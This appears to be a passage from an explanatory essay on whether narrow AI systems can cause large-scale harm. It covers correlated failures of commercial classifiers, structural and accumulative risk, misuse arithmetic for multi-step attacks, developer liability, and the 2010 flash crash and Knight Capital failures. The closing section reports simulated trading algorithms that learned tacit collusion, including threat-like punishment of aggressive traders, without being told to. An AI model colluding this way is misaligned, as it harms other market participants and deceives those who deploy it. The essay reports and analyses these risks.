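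Toups and colleagues applied the idea to commercial products. They studied narrow systems that recognised spoken commands, judged whether a text was positive or negative, or classified the emotion in a photographed face. For each task they compared three companies' products, using eleven datasets in all. Depending on the dataset, all three products failed on the same 0.2% to 18.1% of examples.

On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. The systems were rival products from Microsoft, IBM and Google, so a customer who switched supplier would have avoided fewer of the errors than the separate error rates suggest.

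Improvements did little for the examples that all three products got wrong. When one product improved from one year to the next, both rivals had failed on only about 10% of the examples it newly corrected, compared with 27% of all the examples it could have corrected. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its errors on one set of reviews, and none of them were errors that both rivals had also made.

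These figures measure errors on test examples, not actual harms such as lost jobs. Some examples may also be harder than others for any system, which would make failures overlap even if the companies shared nothing. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. They also report having no trouble labelling the pictures of faces themselves. When they compared skin-disease models with dermatologists, they found that the doctors' results overlapped more than the models' did, so replacing software with people would not necessarily give a patient an independent second opinion. However, the models' results overlapped more for darker skin, while the doctors' did not.

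Hedden and Raghavan have a stronger objection to the worry about jobs. They argue that monoculture doesn't change how many applicants are left out, though it may change which ones. If 100 people apply for 90 posts, ten will be left without one however the employers rank them. Even when every employer uses the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared ranking may make discrimination easier to find, because investigators can connect the outcome to a single algorithm.

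Suppose a flaw in shared software kept a million people out of work for two years, and each lost $50,000 a year. Together they would lose $100 billion. But other people would have taken the jobs, so most of that money would have gone to them instead. The excluded workers would have a serious grievance, but the effect on the economy as a whole might be very small.

The objection works only where the number of places is roughly fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending and college admissions, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. It doesn't fit a fraud-scoring model, because banks have no quota of accounts to freeze, and a shared flaw could lead them to freeze many more accounts without unfreezing others. It also doesn't fit a diagnostic tool that misses a disease, because no other patient gains from the mistake. Their paper also leaves aside sudden shocks that make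 a shared system fail everywhere, which are the danger in the farming comparison.

They do find one criticism of monoculture fairly compelling, that it may stop people from learning. If the first few recruiters ignore a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may take that as a sign of low quality and stop showing it. With separate platforms, the candidate gets several chances to be noticed. In their simulations, separate systems made better choices over time than one shared system of similar quality. A shared system that pooled all the separate systems' information did at least as well, though they doubt that anyone could always build one.

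### Harm without a culprit

Critch and Russell classify harms by accountability, with a decision tree adapted from a method that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a machine can fail. Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harms from technology for which no unified group is primarily accountable.

Two of the other types cover creators who expected a major impact but intended no harm. The harm is "worse than expected" if they thought the product would not endanger society, and "willful indifference" if they foresaw the danger and went ahead anyway. The Waymo stall was too small to need classifying, but it would not have been Type 1, because a single company built and ran the cars.

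Their real-world example of Type 1 is the stock market crash of 2010, in which trading programs from many firms interacted. They also imagine a program that predicts facts about people from public data. Employers use it to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some begin to steal. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and since unemployment predicts theft, they arrest more of the unemployed. News of the arrests reaches the program through social media, and the program then rates those people as even riskier.

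The story describes harm from interaction, because employers, police and software each make the others' behaviour worse. It is a poorer example of untraceable harm, because scientists wrote and released the program, and an investigator could easily find their names. The weakest version of the attribution claim, that investigators can find the developer's contribution, therefore holds. The stronger version, that the developer deserves the blame, fails because the harm depended on what thousands of employers and police officers did with the predictions.

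Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, explain why finding the last person in the chain of events behind a harm may not help much. Analysts usually divide AI risks into misuse, where someone means to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in an unintended way. Both categories focus on one agent who should have acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third, *structural risk*, which arises when a technology changes people's incentives or surroundings so that even careful, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Often, changing one agent's behaviour in these situations would barely change the risk. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

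Supporters of this view cite the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If they did help cause the war, they contributed to millions of deaths while running as their builders intended.

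A narrow AI system might do something similar. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. Software that did nothing except find submarines could undermine that confidence, and in a crisis a frightened government might attack before it lost the ability to retaliate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen". Still, it challenges the size claim more seriously than anything in the research on hiring, because a narrow system that worked perfectly could contribute to a nuclear war.

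An apparently ordinary accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. This explanation still identifies Uber, but it involves more than one faulty component.

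### From small disruptions to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024) takes the argument furthest in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Most writers on AI imagine it as a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Kasirzadeh's alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

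Her method is systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. It follows a disturbance through four stages:

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug or a trading error.
2. The effects spread along existing connections, for instance when other programs rely on the faulty output.
3. The effects grow, because each system adds to the error or because the disturbance returns to where it began and starts again.
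4. The system reaches a critical threshold, after which one more small push changes it abruptly, as glass shatters under rising pressure.

Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military, which she treats as connected parts of one global system. For example, AI that replaces workers may widen inequality, and a government that responds to unrest with more surveillance may provoke more resistance and then add still more surveillance. In the accumulative version, many AI systems each disturb their own area and the damage builds up where those areas interact, whereas a superintelligence would affect every part of the system from a single source.

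She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, hackers use household devices as weapons, and rival blocs run separate financial systems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot and resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

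The scenario shows how harms could add up, but it gives no reason to think they will. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate a probability, and she recommends computer simulations as future work. She also doesn't say how much disruption would bring a society to its threshold. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, since a supporter could say of any stable society that it hasn't reached the threshold yet.

Supporters can reply that this problem weakens a prediction of collapse more than it weakens the case against the size claim. Harm counts as large-scale at $100 billion, far short of the end of civilisation, and economists can at least try to measure it. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, about catastrophes that are not existential. She also accepts critics' point that the accumulation of harms is complex, but where they conclude that it can't be tracked, she sees a reason to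 set up monitoring across different sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks that no single bank can see.

A more damaging objection is that much of the harm in the storm scenario comes from systems that are not narrow. The manipulation depends largely on AI assistants and fabricated media, and the job losses depend on AI that can maintain and improve itself. The remaining systems include facial recognition, feed-ranking systems and trading programs, which might weaken a society but would do much less damage. Kasirzadeh states that her argument also holds for narrower systems with "extreme, uncontrollable capabilities in specific domains", but few of the narrow systems now in use fit that description. Moreover, the trigger is a deliberate attack, so even in this scenario the accumulated harms only make society more vulnerable to it.

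Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is more specific about how harms could make one another worse. Some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. A run of emergencies can use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities may have little reason to fix public problems, and disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

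Without such effects, the totals tend to stay small. Bales mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. It would take roughly 800 attacks of that cost to reach $100 billion. It would take fewer if each attack left hospitals less able to handle the next, but Bales doesn't estimate how many. He deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, and many of his examples also involve language models. A related argument, about gradual disempowerment, concerns more capable AI that takes over most of society's decisions.

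### Can institutions keep up?

Bales acknowledges that one harm can also reduce others, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other kinds of damage. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on such responses. They argue that institutions adapt to new technologies and that societies can build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

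Critch and Russell's own example of lead supports the view that people respond to accumulating harms. No single diner could detect the harm, but food regulators dealt with it by testing products and requiring records. When a trillion dollars briefly vanished from the stock market in 2010, people intervened and reversed the damage. A forecast that adds up harms for twenty years and assumes that nobody responds will nearly always be too high.

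The disagreement is therefore about whether the ability to respond grows or shrinks as harms build up. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits harms that are visible and clearly someone's responsibility, such as a taxi stalled in a junction. It fits the commercial systems that Toups and colleagues studied less well. Developers improved those systems every year, but mostly on examples that a rival product already handled correctly. A company that measures only its own average error has no particular reason to notice the people whom every product fails.

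Sharing a component also makes faults much easier to fix, an advantage the farming comparison leaves out. Waymo could plan an update for every car it had, whereas a farmer can't repair a diseased crop that way. In the worked example, independent systems might have 100 different faults a year for 100 companies to find, while a shared component has one. Its developer can also test it far more thoroughly. If that reduced the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, the average number of failures would drop from 100 to 10.

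The worst case would still be 10,000 failures at once, but it would happen less often. An update meant to repair every customer's system could also introduce a new fault into all of them. Releasing each update to a few customers first would catch many such faults before they spread, but not one like Waymo's, which might stay hidden until the next blackout.

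## The view that a narrow system can be used for mass harm

Harm that accumulates needs many deployments. Deliberate misuse may need only one, provided the system is good at something dangerous. The argument has three premises:

1. Some domains, such as weapons, pathogens and power grids, contain the means to do enormous damage.
2. A system can be extremely good in one of those domains and useless everywhere else.
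3. A person who wants to do harm can supply whatever the system lacks, including the goal.

If all three are true, the worst harm a system can do depends on how dangerous its domain is, and a system doesn't need to be broad to cause mass harm. For example, a program that designs toxins can be as narrow as a chess engine but far more dangerous.

The third premise separates this worry from the fear of a superintelligence. The system needs no aims of its own because a human provides the aims, the planning and the physical work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that skill alone is therefore not enough for a disaster. If a system designed a weapon, for example, someone would still have to build it before it could hurt anyone.

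### From a classification to a forecast

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) gave an early version of this argument in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose decisions or mistakes lead to the disaster. Their scheme has two rows for narrow AI, one for systems that existed at the time and one for "robotic brains" they expected soon, such as military drones and home robots. The table shows some of their examples.

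| Source of the danger | Narrow AI in 2018 | Narrow AI expected soon |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An accident in critical infrastructure | A wrong command to a robotic army |
| Deliberate attack | AI used in dangerous biotechnology | Swarms of small killer drones |
| People taking risks for their own gain | One group using narrow AI to dominate the rest | Early adoption of untested AI |
| Many agents interacting | Mass unemployment | An economy that no longer needs people |

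Turchin and Denkenberger also argued that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, because narrow systems depend mainly on humans. Much research on superintelligence is about aligning an AI's goals with human goals. But making a design tool do exactly what its user wants does not make it safer if the user wants to kill people. Prevention therefore has to focus on the people who use the tool and on whatever else they need to cause harm.

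Their examples are weaker evidence of mass harm than they appear in the table. By "catastrophe" they meant human extinction or the end of civilisation, and they doubted that most narrow systems could cause one alone. They thought killer drones, for example, were more likely to add to global instability. They also considered malicious software containing some narrow AI, and concluded that an attack on a single domain, such as cars or household electronics, would not threaten humanity's survival. A threat of that scale would take many attacks at once, or one program that could infect almost every kind of computer, and such a program would hardly be narrow. So even on their account, breadth matters a good deal to whether AI could end civilisation. It may matter much less for killing a million people, but they did not examine that threshold, and they left the probabilities to future work.

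*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, a November 2025 essay in Transformer, predicts that if AI's abilities keep developing unevenly, the first society-wide risks will come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". It compares such a system to a toddler with a gun. The essay accepts that some dangers, such as losing control of AI, require artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do almost everything humans can.

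A year later, the forecast looks doubtful for hacking. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that general-purpose models have arguably surpassed all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those models are also far from mediocre at everything else. The essay containing the forecast also treats a narrow *skill* as if it were a narrow *system*. One of its examples, a chatbot that flattered its users, is a general-purpose product with a harmful habit. These problems don't refute the argument from dangerous domains, which holds only that a system doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, but they suggest that general systems may become dangerous first.

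### What misuse does to the size claim

The familiar view relies partly on the purpose the developer chose for the system, but someone misusing the system has no reason to keep to that purpose. Suppose a program ranks the weakest points in a power grid so that engineers can reinforce them. The program could pass every test its developer set, and its list would be just as useful to a saboteur.

A record of accidents is a poor guide to misuse. Faults occur at more or less arbitrary times and places, and most do little damage, whereas an attacker chooses the time and place that will do the most. An off switch doesn't help if the attacker is running a private copy, because only the attacker can use it.

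The developer's purpose therefore doesn't limit how much harm misuse can cause. But the attacker still has to complete every other part of the project, and a simple calculation shows how much protection that gives.

### A project with four steps

Suppose a harmful project has four steps, and a group that reaches any step has a 10% chance of completing it. The chance of completing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If a narrow tool raises the chance of completing one step to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or nine in 10,000. That is nine times as high, but still less than one in 1,000.

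Skeptics can point out that 99.91% of attempts still fail, and that even a perfect tool would raise the chance of success only to one in 1,000, because no step's chance of success can exceed 100%. But if a success would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths per attempt rises from 100 to 900, which supports those who worry about misuse. Both readings are correct, and choosing between them would require knowing how many people will try and whether the tool helps with only one step.

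*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm as attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success. A tool can raise any of the three. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that AI help with planning might increase both the number of people able to mount an attack and the number of attempts they can make in a year. If ten groups a year tried the four-step project without the tool, one would succeed every 1,000 years on average. If the tool also attracted 90 more groups a year, and all 100 used it, one would succeed about every 11 years.

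Help with several steps has an even larger effect, as the next table shows for a steady 100 attempts a year.

| Steps raised from 10% to 90% | Chance of success per attempt | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | One every 100 years |
| One | 9 in 10,000 | One every 11 years |
| Two | 81 in 10,000 | One every 15 months |
| Three | 729 in 10,000 | Seven a year |

Narrowness offers some protection, since a tool built for one task will usually help with fewer steps than a general assistant would. But attackers can combine tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, warns that general-purpose agents could help people use specialised biological tools at every stage of the work, by choosing a tool, fixing problems and interpreting the results. The narrow tool would then be one part of a broader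 system and would account for only part of the increase in risk.

The result also depends on which step the tool improves. If three steps each have a 90% chance of success and the fourth has a chance of one in 1,000, the project succeeds about seven times in 10,000. A tool that raises the hard step to 90% raises the project's chance of success to 66%, or 900 times the original chance. A tool that removes the only serious obstacle is therefore much more dangerous than the one in the example with four equally hard steps. Improving a step that everybody can already do adds little danger.

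Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also underestimate the danger when a step can be completed in more than one way. If each step had two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, a group that tried both would complete the step 19% of the time. The whole project would then succeed 13 times in 10,000, even without AI. Anterola and colleagues correct for this in steps where one route can replace another.

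Differences in skill cause a similar problem. Suppose one group in ten can complete all four steps of a project and the other nine can't complete any. Each step has an average success rate of 10%, so multiplying the averages gives a 0.01% chance of finishing. In fact 10% of the groups finish, which is 1,000 times higher. Anterola and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking how likely a group is to complete each step given that it has completed the earlier ones. In this example, that probability is 100% for every step after the first, and the tool would make no difference to the skilled groups.

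### Would the tool make a difference?

Sceptics can use these results to argue that the tool adds little, because beginners will fail at some other step and experts can manage without it.

The claim about beginners holds as long as the other obstacles remain. In biology, GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* finds that technical barriers still make it very unlikely that a lone attacker could engineer an epidemic. Anterola and colleagues accept that a difficult physical step limits what better information can achieve, but they find this reassuring only for now and think it needs monitoring, because automation may take over work that currently requires manual skill.

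The claim about experts also has some support. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states in an explainer that people, even non-experts, can already cause biological harm without AI. If an attacker would have succeeded without the AI tool, the tool caused no additional deaths.

But the dilemma assumes that a tool can only help people do what experts already do. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some specialised tools could advance the scientific frontier instead of lowering the skill needed to reach it. Such a tool would be most useful to experts, and it might make each successful attack more harmful instead of making success more likely. If it made attacks ten times deadlier, the expected harm would be ten times higher even if no more attacks succeeded. This is the best reply to the sceptics, but it applies to fewer people, because a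 group must be both expert and willing to kill on a large scale. The calculation doesn't show how many such groups exist.

A different objection is that the same tools help defenders. The program that ranks weak points in a grid is most useful to the engineers who own the grid, because they can act on the whole list. Defenders also benefit because the chances of completing each step are multiplied together. If a safeguard cuts one of the other steps in the project from 10% to 1%, the chance of success with the tool falls from nine in 10,000 to just under one in 10,000, slightly below the chance without the tool. The safeguard doesn't have to involve AI, so defenders can pick whichever step is easiest to block.

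*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends research on defences of this kind, including worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA and software that helps defenders repair flaws faster. It focuses on general-purpose AI, but screening works the same way whatever software the customer used. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* and make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks.

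How reassuring this is depends on the domain. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. Blocking one step of an attack also protects people only if attackers can't find a way around it. The *Singapore Consensus* made resilience a separate priority this year because rising numbers of AI incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This supports building defences, but it also suggests that many of them are not yet in place.

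### Who answers for misuse

Suppose a university develops and publishes a narrow design tool. A stranger uses it to plan an attack, and a supplier sells him a restricted material without the usual checks. Investigators might know all of this and still disagree about how responsible the university is.

Even showing that the tool mattered could be difficult. In the four-step example, about eight in nine of the attacks that succeed with the tool would have failed without it, assuming that the tool never causes an attack to fail. A tool can therefore be decisive in most successful attacks even though nearly all attempts fail. Investigators of a real attack would have no such figures, and they might not know that the attacker had used AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes this point with the example of a customer whose bank details are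 stolen with AI's help and who may never learn that AI was involved.

The public can blame an attacker and still hold the developer responsible. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 81 people in Britain and the United States a story in which a user orders an AI to hack bank accounts. The developer's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants thought the user and the developer caused the harm about equally. They blamed the user more, but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. The AI in the story was general-purpose and its developer was careless, so the result may not apply to a careful university with a narrow tool.

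Some philosophers would hold several parties fully responsible instead of dividing the blame among them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies a theory by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under which everyone who helped to cause a harm bears full moral responsibility by default, whatever they intended. This default has exceptions, so the original toolmaker is less to blame if, for instance, someone later connects the tool to a much more capable model. Without such exceptions, nearly anyone whose work an attacker found useful would be fully responsible.

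American courts focus mainly on whether misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts tend to treat misuse by a third party as an "intervening cause", which frees the developer from liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. But a developer may not be liable even if the misuse was foreseeable. Some courts have shielded gun makers from claims about misuse they could have foreseen, and states may differ over AI as they have over guns.

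Narrowness could count against a developer. Ramakrishnan argues that the misuse of a narrow model is easier to anticipate, because its developer has only one domain to consider. He opposes holding developers liable for all misuse regardless of fault, since that would punish a company for teaching coding well to someone who turned out to be a thief. But he also opposes exempting them entirely, and favours asking whether they took reasonable care. By that standard, the university in the example would be in a weak position if its tool had an obvious dangerous use that it had not considered.

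*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes how European rules divide responsibility for an action along a chain from an AI system's provider to its deployer and overseer, giving each the share it can bear. The supplier who skipped the checks is outside that chain, so other laws would have to deal with the careless sale.

Large-scale harm creates a further problem for the version of the attribution claim that requires the developer to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability when the sums are enormous, and that a company can't pay more than it has. Few makers of narrow tools could cover $100 billion in damage, so most of the victims' losses would go uncompensated even if a court held the developer entirely to blame.

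## Do failures stay contained? Trading and pricing algorithms

Financial markets are a good place to test the idea that narrow systems fail locally, because programs trade with one another all day, exchanges time-stamp each order to a thousandth of a second or better, and regulators investigate major failures. A 2010 failure in the United States spread across the whole stock market in minutes. Another, in 2012, began inside a single American firm and did most of its damage there.

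### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down about 4% because of worries about European government debt. They fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, spent almost five months working out what had happened.

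According to MarketWatch's summary of the SEC and CFTC findings, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a mutual fund company wanted to protect the shares it owned against a fall in the market. At 2:32 p.m. it began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so selling one is a quick way to insure against a general decline.

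The company left the selling to a program set to trade at 9% of the volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The rule is weak because volume can rise without any new buyers. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's target is to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the target rises to 18,000, even though there are no new buyers.

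Something like this happened. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and seldom hold much, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and began selling them at 2:41. As volume rose, the mutual fund's program sold faster. In 15 seconds shortly after 2:45, the high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped 1.7% in that time, and standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.

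At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb.

The worst few minutes for individual shares were only beginning. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a large price move, and these systems now paused at about the same time. Some firms returned with worse prices, and a significant number left the market altogether. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

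Most prices were normal again by about 3:00. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. They cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from the share's price at 2:40, so a sale at half price still stood.

Each program seems to have done what its owner set it to do. The harm came from how the programs interacted. It spread from futures to shares because other traders were buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, which normally keeps prices in the two markets in line.

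### Three suspects

The regulators' explanation combines a nervous market, a very large order and a program that ignored price. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) supports the emphasis on speed. It compares the price falls in five crashes with those its theory predicts from the amount sold. The temporary fall in 2010 was larger than predicted, which Kyle and Obizhaeva take as a sign that rapid selling makes such falls worse.

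But the regulators' timeline limits how much of the crash can be blamed on the program. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, while long-term sellers as a group had sold more than 80,000, net of their purchases. The program then sold its remaining 40,000 in about six minutes while prices were rising, a faster pace than during the crash. Any contribution it made to the crash must have depended heavily on what other traders were doing.

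Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, tested this with records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade that day and the three days before. It measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. As the market fell, this relationship changed significantly for slower, more traditional market makers but not for the high-frequency traders. The two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

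This suggests that the high-frequency traders did not panic, but it does not rule out that they contributed to the crash. Trading habits that are harmless in a busy market may do a lot of harm when few others are trading. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that these traders tend to take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moves. Their paper is not independent support for the official account, because the regulators drew on an early version of it.

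In 2015 American authorities added a third suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He was a spoofer, which means he placed large orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six huge sell orders a few price steps from the market price and moved them whenever the market moved. On the day of the crash, it changed its orders more than 81,000 times but sold only 81 contracts. The fake orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders.

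Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors cited his "extraordinary cooperation" (BNN Bloomberg, 2020).

His guilt does not show that he caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 New York time, a minute before the steep fall began. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the market and found a growing imbalance, consistent with spoofing, in the hour before the crash. But orders as far from the going price as his had almost no measurable effect on later prices, and the researchers concluded that he was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. They argue that even if he did, nobody could have foreseen it. They could not rule out that someone else's program reacted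 to those distant orders.

Another explanation, suggested by Menkveld and Yueshen in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, is that the traders who normally keep prices equal across venues stopped doing so, which left each seller dependent on a small local pool of buyers. According to INSEAD Knowledge's account of their research, the shares whose prices first diverged across venues were also the first to crash.

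These explanations are compatible, which makes the cause harder to establish. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without Sarao, or without the mutual fund, and analysts can't inspect most of the programs involved because their owners keep them secret. Aldrich and colleagues allow that any of millions of actions that day might have triggered the crash. As with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the market could crash so easily. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* suggests an answer by comparing modern markets to a nuclear power plant, whose parts affect one another quickly and in complicated ways.

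### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012 it set out to install new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the eighth server. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones, and a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server on the morning of 1 August, Power Peg started buying and selling shares with no working counter to stop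 it.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of those positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

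The failure also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they should have while others got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Knight still bore most of the cost, and within a year it had merged with a competitor.

The failure was easy to trace because Knight developed, deployed and used the system itself, which won't always be the case. There was no vendor to dispute responsibility and no customer who had chosen an unusual setting. Even so, Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from that morning. The mutual fund's program in 2010 is a harder case for the attribution claim, because the regulators criticised how the seller had chosen to use it and identified no fault in its code.

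### Brakes on the market

Within weeks of the crash of 6 May 2010, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual stocks. If a large company's share price moved by 10% in five minutes, trading in that stock stopped across the United States for five minutes. The older circuit breakers, which halt the whole market, had not triggered during the crash, and regulators began to reconsider those settings as well.

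The case for these brakes rests largely on the five-second pause in Chicago, after which prices turned. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that another change coincided with the turn. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could finally tell old prices from new ones. The pause may have been necessary for their return, but not enough by itself. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not think delayed data was the main cause of the crash.

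Later crashes don't settle whether circuit breakers work. INSEAD Knowledge mentions one crash in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and several in 2019. American government bonds crashed in October 2014 and the pound in October 2016, but the circuit breakers for American shares don't cover either market. On 24 August 2015, more than a thousand automatic pauses in American shares and funds failed to keep prices orderly, and some traders thought the pauses made matters worse. In March 2020 the market-wide breakers halted trading on four days, but investors were worried about the pandemic, so a recovery within minutes wasn't expected. Circuit breakers limit how far a price can move before people look at it, but it is unproven whether they prevent crashes.

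A price trigger also does little to stop a firm from losing money quickly at roughly normal prices. The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010 to address that risk. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, and their chief executives must certify those controls every year.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had broken it, and paid $12 million in what SEC (2013) describes as the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The rule did not prevent the accident, but it made fault much easier to establish, because the regulator could point to a missing required control instead of having to prove negligence from scratch.

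### Programs that learn

None of the programs described so far is known to have learned its behavior from data. The mutual fund's program, Sarao's program and Knight's router all followed rules written by people. Some high-frequency traders may have used models fitted to data, but their methods are secret. The crashes are therefore evidence about what fast, connected automation can do, and they are relevant to AI only because AI systems can also be fast and connected.

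Another danger is that programs that learn may find a profitable strategy nobody asked for. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using simulated traders that learn by trial and error. Each trader has private information about what an asset is worth. They each earn more if they all hold back, because trading aggressively on that information soon makes the price reflect it, leaving little profit. The traders learned to hold back without communicating or being told to cooperate.

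The trading algorithms learned to hold back in two ways. When there was little random trading, they learned something like a threat. If the price suggested that one of them had traded too aggressively, the others did the same for a while, which made the aggression unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the cause was closer to a learning error. An algorithm that lost money on an aggressive move through bad luck rarely tried that move again. Because all the algorithms learned in the same way, they all became too cautious, which was profitable for them.

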